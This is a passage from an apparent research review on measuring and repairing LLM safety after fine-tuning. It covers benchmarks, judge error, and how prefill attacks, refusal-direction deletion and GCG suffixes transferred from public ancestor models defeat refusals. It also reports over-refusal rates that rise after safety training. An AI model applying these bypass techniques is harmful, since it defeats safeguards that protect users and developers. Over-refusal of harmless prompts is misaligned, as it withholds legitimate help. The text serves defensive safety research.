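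The recovered share becomes meaningless when the damage was slight, because the denominator is close to zero. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on harmless tasks and applied Safe LoRA, the projection method described earlier. They then asked 1,840 harmful questions. In Qwen-3-8B, training on yes/no reading questions raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.80% to 7.10%, a difference of five or six answers. The rate was 6.49% for the safest repaired version and 8.16% for the one most accurate at the task, so the formula gives recovered shares of 203% and −353%.

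The recovered share can also have the wrong sign when training did no damage. Training on school mathematics lowered the smaller Qwen-3-4B's rate from 27.01% to 8.46%. Safe LoRA lowered it further, to 6.59%, but this improvement gives a recovered share of −10%.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the fine-tuned and repaired versions separately, by accuracy or by harmfulness, so the two versions being compared may come from different training runs. For a clean comparison, testers should repair the same model whose damage they measured, and also report performance on the customer's task. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on science questions, the safest repaired version gave harmful answers 6.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the unrepaired one, but its accuracy was 46.3% instead of 55.4%.

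### What the main test sets contain

Papers on this topic repeatedly use six public test sets. AdvBench, from 2023, is a list of short harmful instructions written by a language model. HarmBench adds requests that come with a supporting document or image, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Researchers can tune their methods on 100 of its 510 requests, and the other 410 are reserved for final testing.

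*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business model with one about businesses that have illegally used donations. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses questions with checkable answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour. This makes it easier to judge whether a model's answer is any good.

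| Test set | Contents | Size | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Short harmful instructions | 520 | Search for refusal phrases, or a model judge |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests in seven subject areas | 400 text, 110 with images | Trained classifier; a hash comparison for copyrighted text |
| JailbreakBench | Ten categories of misuse, with harmless partners | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | Llama-3-70B as judge |
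| StrongREJECT | Six categories that major developers all prohibit | 313 | Usefulness from 0 to 1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 narrow categories, ten requests each | 440 | Trained classifier: fulfilled or refused |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with harmful contrasts | 250 harmless, 200 harmful | Share of harmless prompts refused |

XSTest and the harmless half of JailbreakBench measure over-refusal. A repair test needs at least one of them, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the other sets. Evaluators should run it on all three models. Chao and colleagues warn that some of JailbreakBench's harmless requests are borderline, so the original model's refusal rate is a better baseline than zero.

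None of these sets covers prompt injection, where an attack can succeed without producing any harmful text.

AdvBench has become the least useful of these benchmarks. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520 prompts, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Mazeika and colleagues could answer half of a sample of 20 AdvBench requests with a Google search, but none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with supporting text. As plain requests, AdvBench prompts are now probably too easy a test to distinguish well-aligned models, but they still distinguish models when an attack disguises them, as the experiments with 30 attacks below show.

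StrongREJECT has a similar limit because it was designed to include only questions that the leading models of the time refused, so a high refusal rate on the undisguised versions is unsurprising. SORRY-Bench, by contrast, includes requests for political persuasion and for medical, legal and financial advice. Some developers allow these, so a perfect refusal rate isn't an obvious goal on those requests.

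Contamination is harder to establish than wear, because showing it requires knowing what a model was trained on. All six sets are public, so by 2026 developers could easily have trained on them, deliberately or not. The sets also overlap. About 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and about a tenth of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench. A researcher who repairs a model with AdvBench prompts and tests it on JailbreakBench is therefore reusing some material. The safest course is to remove every test prompt that resembles the repair data and add some newly written ones.

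The choice of test set can reverse a conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. By the end of training, it gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The same judge scored both sets of answers.

### Why refusal rate and ASR don't add up to 100%

Some answers are both refusals and successful attacks, because a model may open with an apology and then provide what the user asked for. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% therefore does not reliably give the attack success rate, or vice versa. Mazeika and colleagues consider this problem common enough that they test judges on such answers before relying on them.

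Some answers neither refuse outright nor comply with the harmful request. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one model that Fraser and colleagues had fine-tuned replied with a mild remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench classifier counted the request as fulfilled, although a separate tool rated the reply's toxicity at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can also answer safely without a flat refusal by declining the harmful part of a request while explaining the danger or pointing to help.

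Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmful requests. It refuses 70, refuses and then complies in 5, complies openly in 10, goes off topic in 10 and gives safe advice in 5. A search for refusal phrases finds 75 refusals, which implies an ASR of 25%. A careful reader counts 15 successful attacks. The search missed 5 harmful answers and counted 15 harmless ones as successful attacks. Because these errors partly offset each other, the ASR is off by only 10 percentage points even though the search misclassified 20 answers.

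Even careful readers need to decide what counts as success. HarmBench counts a clear attempt, so a malicious program with bugs in it still qualifies. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its competence. StrongREJECT combines the two:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, then rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 4 for specific and 2 for convincing scores $(0.75+0.25)/2=0.5$.

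HarmBench's rule is better for testing whether a repaired model has regained its disposition to refuse. Under StrongREJECT's rule, a repair that made the model less competent would also lower the score, which a reader could mistake for restored safety. However, StrongREJECT's rule gives a better estimate of what an attacker would gain.

### How far to trust the judge

Researchers have checked the common judges against human labels. Chao and colleagues used 300 prompts and answers, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Three experts labelled them and agreed about 95% of the time. The table shows how the judges' verdicts compared with these labels, beside the agreement Mazeika and colleagues measured on their own labelled answers. A false positive is a harmless answer that the judge counted as a successful jailbreak, and a false negative is a successful jailbreak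 that it missed.

| Judge | Agreement, Chao and colleagues | False positives | False negatives | Agreement, Mazeika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | – |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 88.4% |
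| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | – |

Phrase matching does badly in both comparisons. Souly and colleagues got the same result from 1,361 answers that five people had rated for harm. On their scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average, while the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's own judge were each within about 0.01. Studies that use phrase matching, such as the one that introduced Safe LoRA, therefore need a second judge before anyone compares their attack success rates with those of other papers.

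The rest of the ranking is less settled. The HarmBench classifier matched 93% of its makers' human labels and 78% of those from Chao and colleagues. StrongREJECT's judge also performed best in a comparison that its makers ran. A judge's published accuracy may not carry over to a new kind of answer.

These errors matter most when the true ASR is low, which is where a good repair ends up. If a judge has a false positive rate of $f$ and a false negative rate of $n$, a true rate $t$ appears as

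$$m = f+(1-f-n)\,t.$$

If the judge had the error rates shown for Llama-3-70B in the table, a true ASR of 2% would be measured as 13.3%. The actual error is probably smaller, because a plain refusal is easier to recognise than much of the material in that comparison. Still, a measured ASR of a few per cent could be mostly judge errors, so someone should read the answers counted as successful attacks.

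The recovered share avoids this problem only if the judge makes the same mistakes equally often on all three models. In that case, the term $f$ cancels in each subtraction and the factor $1-f-n$ cancels in the division. But there is evidence that the judge's error rates differ between models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often answered harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe. The model's measured harmful rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and the safest version with Safe LoRA scored 4.5%, for an apparent recovered share of 204%. At least some of the measured damage was probably meaningless replies that the judge mislabelled.

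They recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and a high value can mean that the answers are incoherent. Another useful check is to have people label a random sample of answers from each of the three models, including the repaired one, which *The Art of (Mis)alignment* left out.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model can comply and still give a bad answer. Translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. To find out why, they tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had no reason to refuse, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer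 quality.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers that got through. The tax is the fraction of the model's accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{base}}},$$

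where $A_{\text{base}}$ is accuracy before the model learned to refuse and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is accuracy among the answers it gave under attack. Refusals don't count towards the second figure, so the tax measures quality separately from success.

The largest tax, about 91%, was for PAIR on school mathematics. In this attack, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. The 70-billion-weight Llama model normally solved 93.9% of these problems, so a 91% tax reduces its accuracy to about 8%. Accuracy fell little when the attack filled the prompt with many examples of compliance or fine-tuned the refusals away. The tax was about the same for larger and smaller models.

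The test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was more realistic because Nikolić and colleagues relied on the refusals its developer had trained into it. They rewrote mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, and used versions about unicorns and potions to check that unfamiliar wording alone wasn't lowering accuracy. Two attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks.

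Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often their eight jailbreaks succeeded and how much they reduced answer quality, but Souly and colleagues found that the more successful of their 37 tended to reduce it more. Either way, ASR alone isn't enough to rank attacks by the harm they enable.

Neither study tested a repaired model, but the tax affects how to interpret a repair's results. A damaged model may answer harmful requests at nearly full quality, since fine-tuning away refusals does little to degrade its answers. If the repaired model answers the same request only under a jailbreak with a high tax, the answer may be worse, in which case the repair has helped even if the ASR stays high. This benefit is limited, though. When Souly and colleagues took the best result from all their jailbreaks for each question, the average StrongREJECT score was at least 0.95 for each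 of three aligned models.

### Thirty attacks under one set of rules

Published ASRs for different attacks are hard to compare because they usually come from different prompts, models and judges. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code. One agent plans the implementation, another writes it and a third checks it against the plan. The system reproduced 30 attacks, taking an average of 28 minutes for each.

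Under settings matched to the original papers, the reproduced attack success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average is small because errors in both directions largely cancelled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. For five attacks, the mean success rate was 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they could also consult the original code. A poor reimplementation can therefore make a repair look stronger than it is.

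Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. None was a repaired model. The newest was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which has since been superseded:

| Model | Mean ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted half the attacks completely. A tester who used only those attacks would have called it secure. The models also had different weak points. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure, such as computer code, succeeded 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% against GPT-OSS-120B.

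The age of the attacks also matters. TAP, published in 2023, succeeded 86% of the time in the matched reproduction on GPT-4o but never against GPT-5.1. The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 dates from October 2025. A repair test that uses only well-known older jailbreaks may measure whether the developer has already dealt with them.

This is a reason to test repaired models against a small set of attacks that work in different ways, including recent ones, and to report the result and recovered share separately for each. The mean across attacks is a poor summary because an attacker can use whichever one works best.

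### How much scores vary between runs

Two models that went through the same fine-tuning can get noticeably different safety scores. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on either Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. They tested each model on SORRY-Bench after each of five passes over the data.

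Fine-tuning did damage in every case, raising the share of requests fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes over Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Someone who damaged one copy, repaired another and compared the two could mistake a gap of that size for the effect of the repair.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it usually picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. When the researchers tested each model five times at a temperature of 0.7, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One model refused a request to demean foreign students in one run and complied in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no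 clear effect on the Mistral models.

Fraser and colleagues did not test repaired models, but similar variation is likely there because many repairs are themselves short rounds of fine-tuning, sometimes with ten examples or fewer. A convincing study would repeat the whole sequence of damage and repair with several seeds and report the range of recovered shares. It would also sample several answers to each prompt at the temperatures users can choose.

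### What zero successes can establish

A repaired model that withstands all 200 attacks in a test has a measured ASR of 0%, but its true ASR could be higher. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successful attacks is $(1-p)^{200}$. At $p=1\%$, the model would still have a 13% chance of passing the test.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. For zero successes in $n$ trials, the upper end of the widely used Wilson interval is

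$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96,$$

which comes to $3.84/203.84$, or about 1.9%, for 200 trials. An exact calculation gives 1.8%. With the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the Wilson limit is 3.7%, and with the 313 in StrongREJECT it is 1.2%. A rate of 1.9% is small for a single attempt, but it offers much less protection against someone who can keep trying.

The trials are often not independent. If the 200 attacks consist of 50 harmful goals in four disguises each, and the disguises for a goal tend to succeed or fail together, the test gives little more information than 50 independent trials. The upper limit for 50 trials is 7.1%. AdvBench has the same problem because it repeats requests for bomb-making instructions.

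Testing all three models on the same prompts allows researchers to compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the original fails on 10 of 200 prompts, and the repaired model fails on the same 10 and on 6 others. All six disagreements go against the repaired model. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all six would go in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so this result is fair evidence that the repair is incomplete. The totals alone are less conclusive, because the intervals for the two failure rates (2.7% to 9.0% and 5.0% to 12.6%) overlap, which suggests that the difference could be chance. Readers can make the prompt-by-prompt comparison only if researchers publish more than the totals.

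An interval also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Fifteen of the 30 attacks on GPT-OSS-120B never succeeded. Running only those fifteen on thousands more prompts would have narrowed the interval around zero but missed a different attack that succeeded 82% of the time.

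## Why can a model that refuses again still be broken?

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The better-known one is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that gets past those words without refusing goes on to comply. The other is that refusal depends on one or a few features inside the model, which a suitable input can suppress. Researchers first proposed both to explain why ordinary aligned models fail, and most of the evidence comes from models whose safety was never damaged or restored.

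### Safety that is a few words deep

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on everything before it. The probability of a particular harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is therefore a product,

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product small by shrinking either factor. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mostly shrinks the probability of the opening, and call the result shallow alignment. In the extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1. The model never starts the harmful answer, but it always finishes one that somebody else has started.

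A prefill attack exploits this by writing the start of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open model can do that, and some companies have offered prefilling as a feature of their services. Other attackers search for a prompt that makes the model likely to start its reply by agreeing.

Suppose that a model's answers to harmful requests open either with a refusal, after which nothing harmful follows, or with agreement:

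| Model | Opens with agreement | Harmful answer after agreeing | ASR, plain request | ASR, prefill attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Damaged | 80% | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| Repaired | 2% | 95% | 1.9% | 95% |

This repair changed only how often the model agrees. It undid almost all the damage on plain requests but none of it under the prefill attack.

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, measured these probabilities for an original model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It refused 90.67% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced it to open with a refusal, 3.67% of its answers were still harmful, and when they forced a different opening, 87% were. Combining the figures gives

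$$0.907\times 0.037+0.093\times 0.87\approx 0.114,$$

or an ASR of about 11%. The measured rate on plain requests was 8.7%, perhaps because a forced opening differs from one the model chooses itself. Even if further training made this model open every answer with a refusal, the 87% could stay exactly where it was.

### The evidence for shallow alignment

The models that Qi and colleagues tested refused in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two phrases. Making the unaligned version of the model begin with a similar phrase lowered its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, much as a fixed apology restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' damaged models. A model can therefore look safe without having learned to keep the rest of its answer safe.

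The researchers then compared the next-token predictions of aligned and unaligned models along the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less later. The aligned Llama model's attack success rate was close to zero without any prefill, 42.1% when the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

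Ordinary training gives a model little practice in stopping a harmful answer it has already begun. People who write sample answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful answer that it would need to stop.

Shallow alignment would also explain why fine-tuning damages safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

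To test whether depth matters, they gave the same model extra training on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. They started from the original model, so this did not test the repair of a broken one. They also mixed in everyday instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 prefilled tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. It fell less against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find text to add to the request, from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench.

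### Longer openings and later fine-tuning

The deeper training, which teaches a model to refuse in mid-answer, also has a limit. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled answers with up to thousands of harmful tokens and looked for a refusal in the next 50. At 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets, while a version given this training refused 47% to 61% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The test searched for refusal phrases, so it would have missed cases where a model changed the subject without refusing.

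Fine-tuning on harmless data also removes the added depth quickly. After 50 steps on Alpaca, the deeper-trained Gemma model's refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90% to 10%. So a provider who starts with a deeply aligned model may lose that protection when a customer fine-tunes it, and tests on plain requests wouldn't show whether a later repair had restored it.

Preference training can reach further into an answer if it is done in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers. It also resisted prefill attacks better. The choice and order of training examples may therefore affect how far into an answer a DPO repair reaches.

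### Prefill attacks on repaired models

Two studies from November 2025 with the same lead author tested repaired models against prefill attacks. Both damaged Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by fine-tuning it on Dolly with LoRA and tested the repairs on AdvBench.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, try to make harmful text less probable without disturbing what the customer's training taught. Their update to the weights is approximately

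$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}},$$

where $\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$ is the direction that most rapidly makes harmful text less probable and $H$ measures curvature, meaning how sharply the loss on the customer's data rises as the weights move. Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 6, but the curvature is 3 for one and 0.5 for the other. The first moves by 2 and the second by 12, so most of the change falls where the customer's task is least sensitive. The method also shrinks the LoRA weights slightly at each step, which by itself pulls the model back towards the original.

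For the prefill attack, the researchers supplied four tokens of a non-refusing opening. The ASR was 78.4% for the damaged model, 63.0% for the repaired one and 47.4% for a reference that they call the base model. That term often means a model without alignment, but here it is the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before fine-tuning. The recovered share is therefore

$$\frac{78.4-63.0}{78.4-47.4}=\frac{15.4}{31.0}\approx 50\%.$$

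On plain requests, the rates were 25.5%, 3.0% and 1.4%, a recovered share of about 93%. Anyone who tested only plain requests would have concluded that the repair was nearly complete.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment is shallow because training on the later part of an answer is incomplete. They argue that training signals are stronger for early tokens, partly because early tokens influence everything that follows. To find where training is incomplete, they look for "base-favored tokens", to which the unaligned model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does.

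At each step of an answer, the researchers lowered the scores of base-favored tokens in proportion to the two models' disagreement. This cut the original Llama model's ASR under four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. The experiment shows that exaggerating the effect of alignment throughout an answer can stop the attack. It is weaker evidence that training was unfinished, because two different probability distributions always disagree in both directions, so some base-favored tokens would exist however thorough the training was. There were also more of them at the start of answers, where training supposedly worked best, than later (about 45 compared with 35).

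Their repair first trains the damaged model to imitate the original on school mathematics. It then penalises the base-favored tokens in harmful answers, while the model learns from a teacher whose scores exaggerate the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions. The table also includes the same researchers' result for Safe LoRA, the projection method. The recovered shares are calculated using the damaged model's 78.4% from the curvature study.

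| Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, plain requests | Recovered share | ASR, four-token prefill | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% | – | 47.4% | – |
| Damaged | 25.5% | – | 78.4% | – |
| Repaired with Safe LoRA | 11.0% | 60% | 73.4% | 16% |
| Repaired with the curvature method | 3.0% | 93% | 63.0% | 50% |
| Repaired by penalising base-favored tokens | 1.0% | 102% | 44.5% | 109% |

The last repair brought the model fully back to its original level, but the attack still succeeded 44.5% of the time. With fewer than 400 prompts, the difference between 44.5% and 47.4% could easily be chance. Most of the remaining weakness was already in the original model, and a repair meant to restore that model isn't designed to remove it.

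A longer opening makes that weakness much worse. When the researchers supplied the whole opening sentence instead of four tokens, the original model's ASR rose to 90.1%. They don't report how the repaired models fared against the longer opening. The same penalty, applied to the original model before any damage, lowered its ASR from 90.1% to 14.8%, so the method can do more than restore the original level of safety. The repaired model's ASR was well above 14.8%, even though the match with the earlier 47.4% suggests that this model faced only the short openings. Bach and colleagues note that fine-tuning leaves changes that interfere with detecting base-favored tokens, which may be part of the reason.

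These results come from one model and one customer dataset. They show that repairs can recover plain refusals much more fully than resistance to prefill, but they don't show how common or how large this gap is in other models or datasets.

### Refusal as a feature that an input can suppress

An attacker who can't write the start of the answer has to get the model to generate it. The explanation based on internal features addresses how that happens.

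In many models, refusal depends on the refusal direction that steering methods add. Researchers can also delete this direction, $r$, from an activation $h$:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r,$$

which keeps everything in $h$ except the part that points along $r$. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, deleted this one direction from Llama 3 8B. Its ASR on plain harmful requests rose from 2.5% to 92.0%. In three other models, the ASR after deletion was between 60% and 91%.

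Deleting a direction requires control of the model, but a prompt can also weaken it. Coalson and Hong found that all six jailbreaks they tested considerably reduced the direction's activity, by up to 83%. They call such models "fail-open" because the failure of one part lets the harmful answer through.

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect such inputs. They treat a prompt as a point in a continuous space and consider the small movement that would push the model most strongly from refusing towards answering. They then remove any part of this movement that would affect whether the model recognizes the request as harmful. For example, if the movement is (2, 5) and only the first coordinate affects that recognition, the remainder is (0, 5). They call the remainder a refusal-escape direction. An attacker who keeps moving the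 prompt along such directions could turn a refusal into an answer without changing the request's harmful meaning.

Removing every escape direction would require some parts of the network to cancel effects that arise in others while still supporting harmless answers. Chen and colleagues derive a trade-off between safety and usefulness from this, but it depends on their assumptions, including one about how the model represents harmful meaning. Prompts are also made of separate tokens, so an attacker may not be able to write text that moves the model in the required direction.

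### Training several refusal features

If one feature is a single point of failure, adding independent ones should help. Coalson and Hong borrow the term "fail-closed" from security engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when a part breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. Their training runs in ten rounds. In each round, they

1. find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing
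2. block this direction and all those found earlier, at every layer
3. train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts anyway, while staying close to its original behaviour on 4,700 harmless ones with nothing blocked.

The model can't use its old refusal features in the third step, so it has to develop a new one. After training, Coalson and Hong blocked all ten directions in Llama 3 8B at once, and the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. They had trained a comparison model while blocking only the newest direction in each round. Blocking all of that model's directions raised its attack success rate to 97%, so the refusal features it had learned weren't independent.

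The researchers tested five models on 200 harmful prompts under six attacks, but used only 100 prompts for GCG on the largest model. They ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR separately against each defended model. GCG and AutoDAN use access to the model to search for effective prompts. The other three attacks were a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, persuasive rewordings of the request (PAP), and reordering the request's words to disguise it (FlipAttack).

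| Model | Mean ASR before | Mean ASR after | XSTest refusals before | XSTest refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 28% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 6% | 4% |

After training, the attack success rate averaged 1.6% across the models. The exception was FlipAttack on Gemma 2 9B, which still succeeded 21.5% of the time.

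The training also increased over-refusal. The average refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from about 8% to 20%. Coalson and Hong emphasise a compliance rate of 88.5%, but this figure also includes everyday Alpaca instructions, which the models almost never refuse. The XSTest sample had only 50 prompts, so a single prompt changes a model's refusal rate by 2 percentage points. The training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, so refusal rates might be higher on unfamiliar kinds of harmless prompts. Two of the models refused fewer harmless prompts when trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and were about as robust.

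The method doesn't clearly beat every alternative. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to refuse even when its activations are disturbed, had an average attack success rate of 2.1%, and the difference from the method's 1.6% was not statistically significant. However, latent adversarial training refused more harmless prompts.

### Weighing the two explanations

If shallow alignment fully explained why repaired models still fail, a repair that mainly restores the opening refusal should work on plain requests and fail under prefill. Training the model to refuse partway through an answer should also protect it against jailbreaks that get it to start its answer agreeably. The repaired Llama models fit the first prediction reasonably well, but the curvature method undid half the damage under prefill, so its effect extended beyond the opening.

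The prediction about jailbreaks did badly on Gemma 2 9B. Zhang and colleagues found that mid-answer training made the model much more resistant to prefill attacks, but AutoDAN's success rate went from 92% to 94%. Coalson and Hong found that FlipAttack succeeded 82% of the time with or without such training. They traced this failure to the refusal direction, which the attack had suppressed by 96.4%. Their next test gave good causal evidence for the feature explanation in this case. Restoring the direction while the model was answering reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, whereas adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%.

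In the other four models, mid-answer training lowered the mean ASR across the six attacks to between 2.2% and 9.0%. Three of these models then refused at least 60% of the XSTest prompts, so part of their resistance may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

If suppressible features alone explained why attacks succeed, a repair that restores a single refusal direction would also restore a single point of failure. SPECTRA and simple steering, which both add such a direction, would be obvious candidates for this weakness. Disguises that worked on the original model should then work on the repaired one, and giving the model independent refusal features should stop the attacks.

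Llama 3 8B shows most clearly that a model can resist some attacks and remain vulnerable to others. After fail-closed training, it resisted almost all the jailbreaks and kept refusing when Coalson and Hong blocked ten directions. Yet prefill attacks of 5 to 25 tokens still succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Across all five models, the training lowered the attack success rate under prefill from 49.6% to 21.7%, and three of them had very low rates.

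Even if a model's refusals depend on one feature, a prompt may not be able to exploit it. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training had a mean ASR of 2.0% under the six jailbreaks, but deleting its refusal direction raised the ASR on plain requests to 51.5%.

One model gained resistance to prefill attacks but did not resist jailbreaks, and another resisted jailbreaks but not prefill attacks. The two weaknesses are probably at least partly separate, and a repair can fix one without fixing the other.

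Shallow alignment may be partly a matter of when a model uses its refusal features. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. After 500 prefilled tokens, this raised the refusal rate of the ordinary Gemma 2 9B from at most 1.3% to between 79% and 94%. A simple classifier could also tell harmful answers from harmless ones using the model's activations at the marker, and it still flagged about 90% of the harmful ones after the model was fine-tuned on harmful data. The model evidently represented harm mid-answer, but it normally used this information only at the start of its turn.

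All this evidence about features comes from original models or models with extra safety training. The two repair studies ran prefill attacks but didn't measure the refusal direction. Measuring it under the same jailbreaks in the original, damaged and repaired models would show whether a repair makes refusal harder to suppress or restores it only for plain requests.

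## Do attacks built on another model work on a repaired one?

Attacks built on another model can probably defeat many repaired models, especially if the other model is the public one that the repaired model was derived from. But most of the evidence is indirect, because the main study of such attacks used fine-tuned models that had never stopped refusing plain requests, and tests on models that lost and then regained their refusals are hard to find.

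Transfer matters here because a repaired model usually has a public ancestor. Most of the repairs described above start from Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral models, whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker can use the ancestor as the source. Finding out which ancestor to download is often easy. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some companies advertise which open model they built on, and that earlier research identified a model's ancestor from queries alone with over 90% accuracy.

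The repair may help this attacker, because a completely successful one would bring back the original model's refusals along with their weaknesses. Safe LoRA and the merging methods move damaged weights back towards the original, and Gong and colleagues train the damaged model to represent harmful instructions as the original did.

### What GCG searches for

Most transfer studies use greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix or trigger, to a harmful request. GCG looks for the suffix $s$ that makes an agreeing answer most probable:

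$$\max_{s}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x\oplus s)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\oplus$ joins the two texts, $y$ is the start of a reply that agrees to help, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The search uses gradients, so the attacker needs full access to the source model. The resulting suffix often looks like gibberish. The attacker can make one suffix for a single request or for many.

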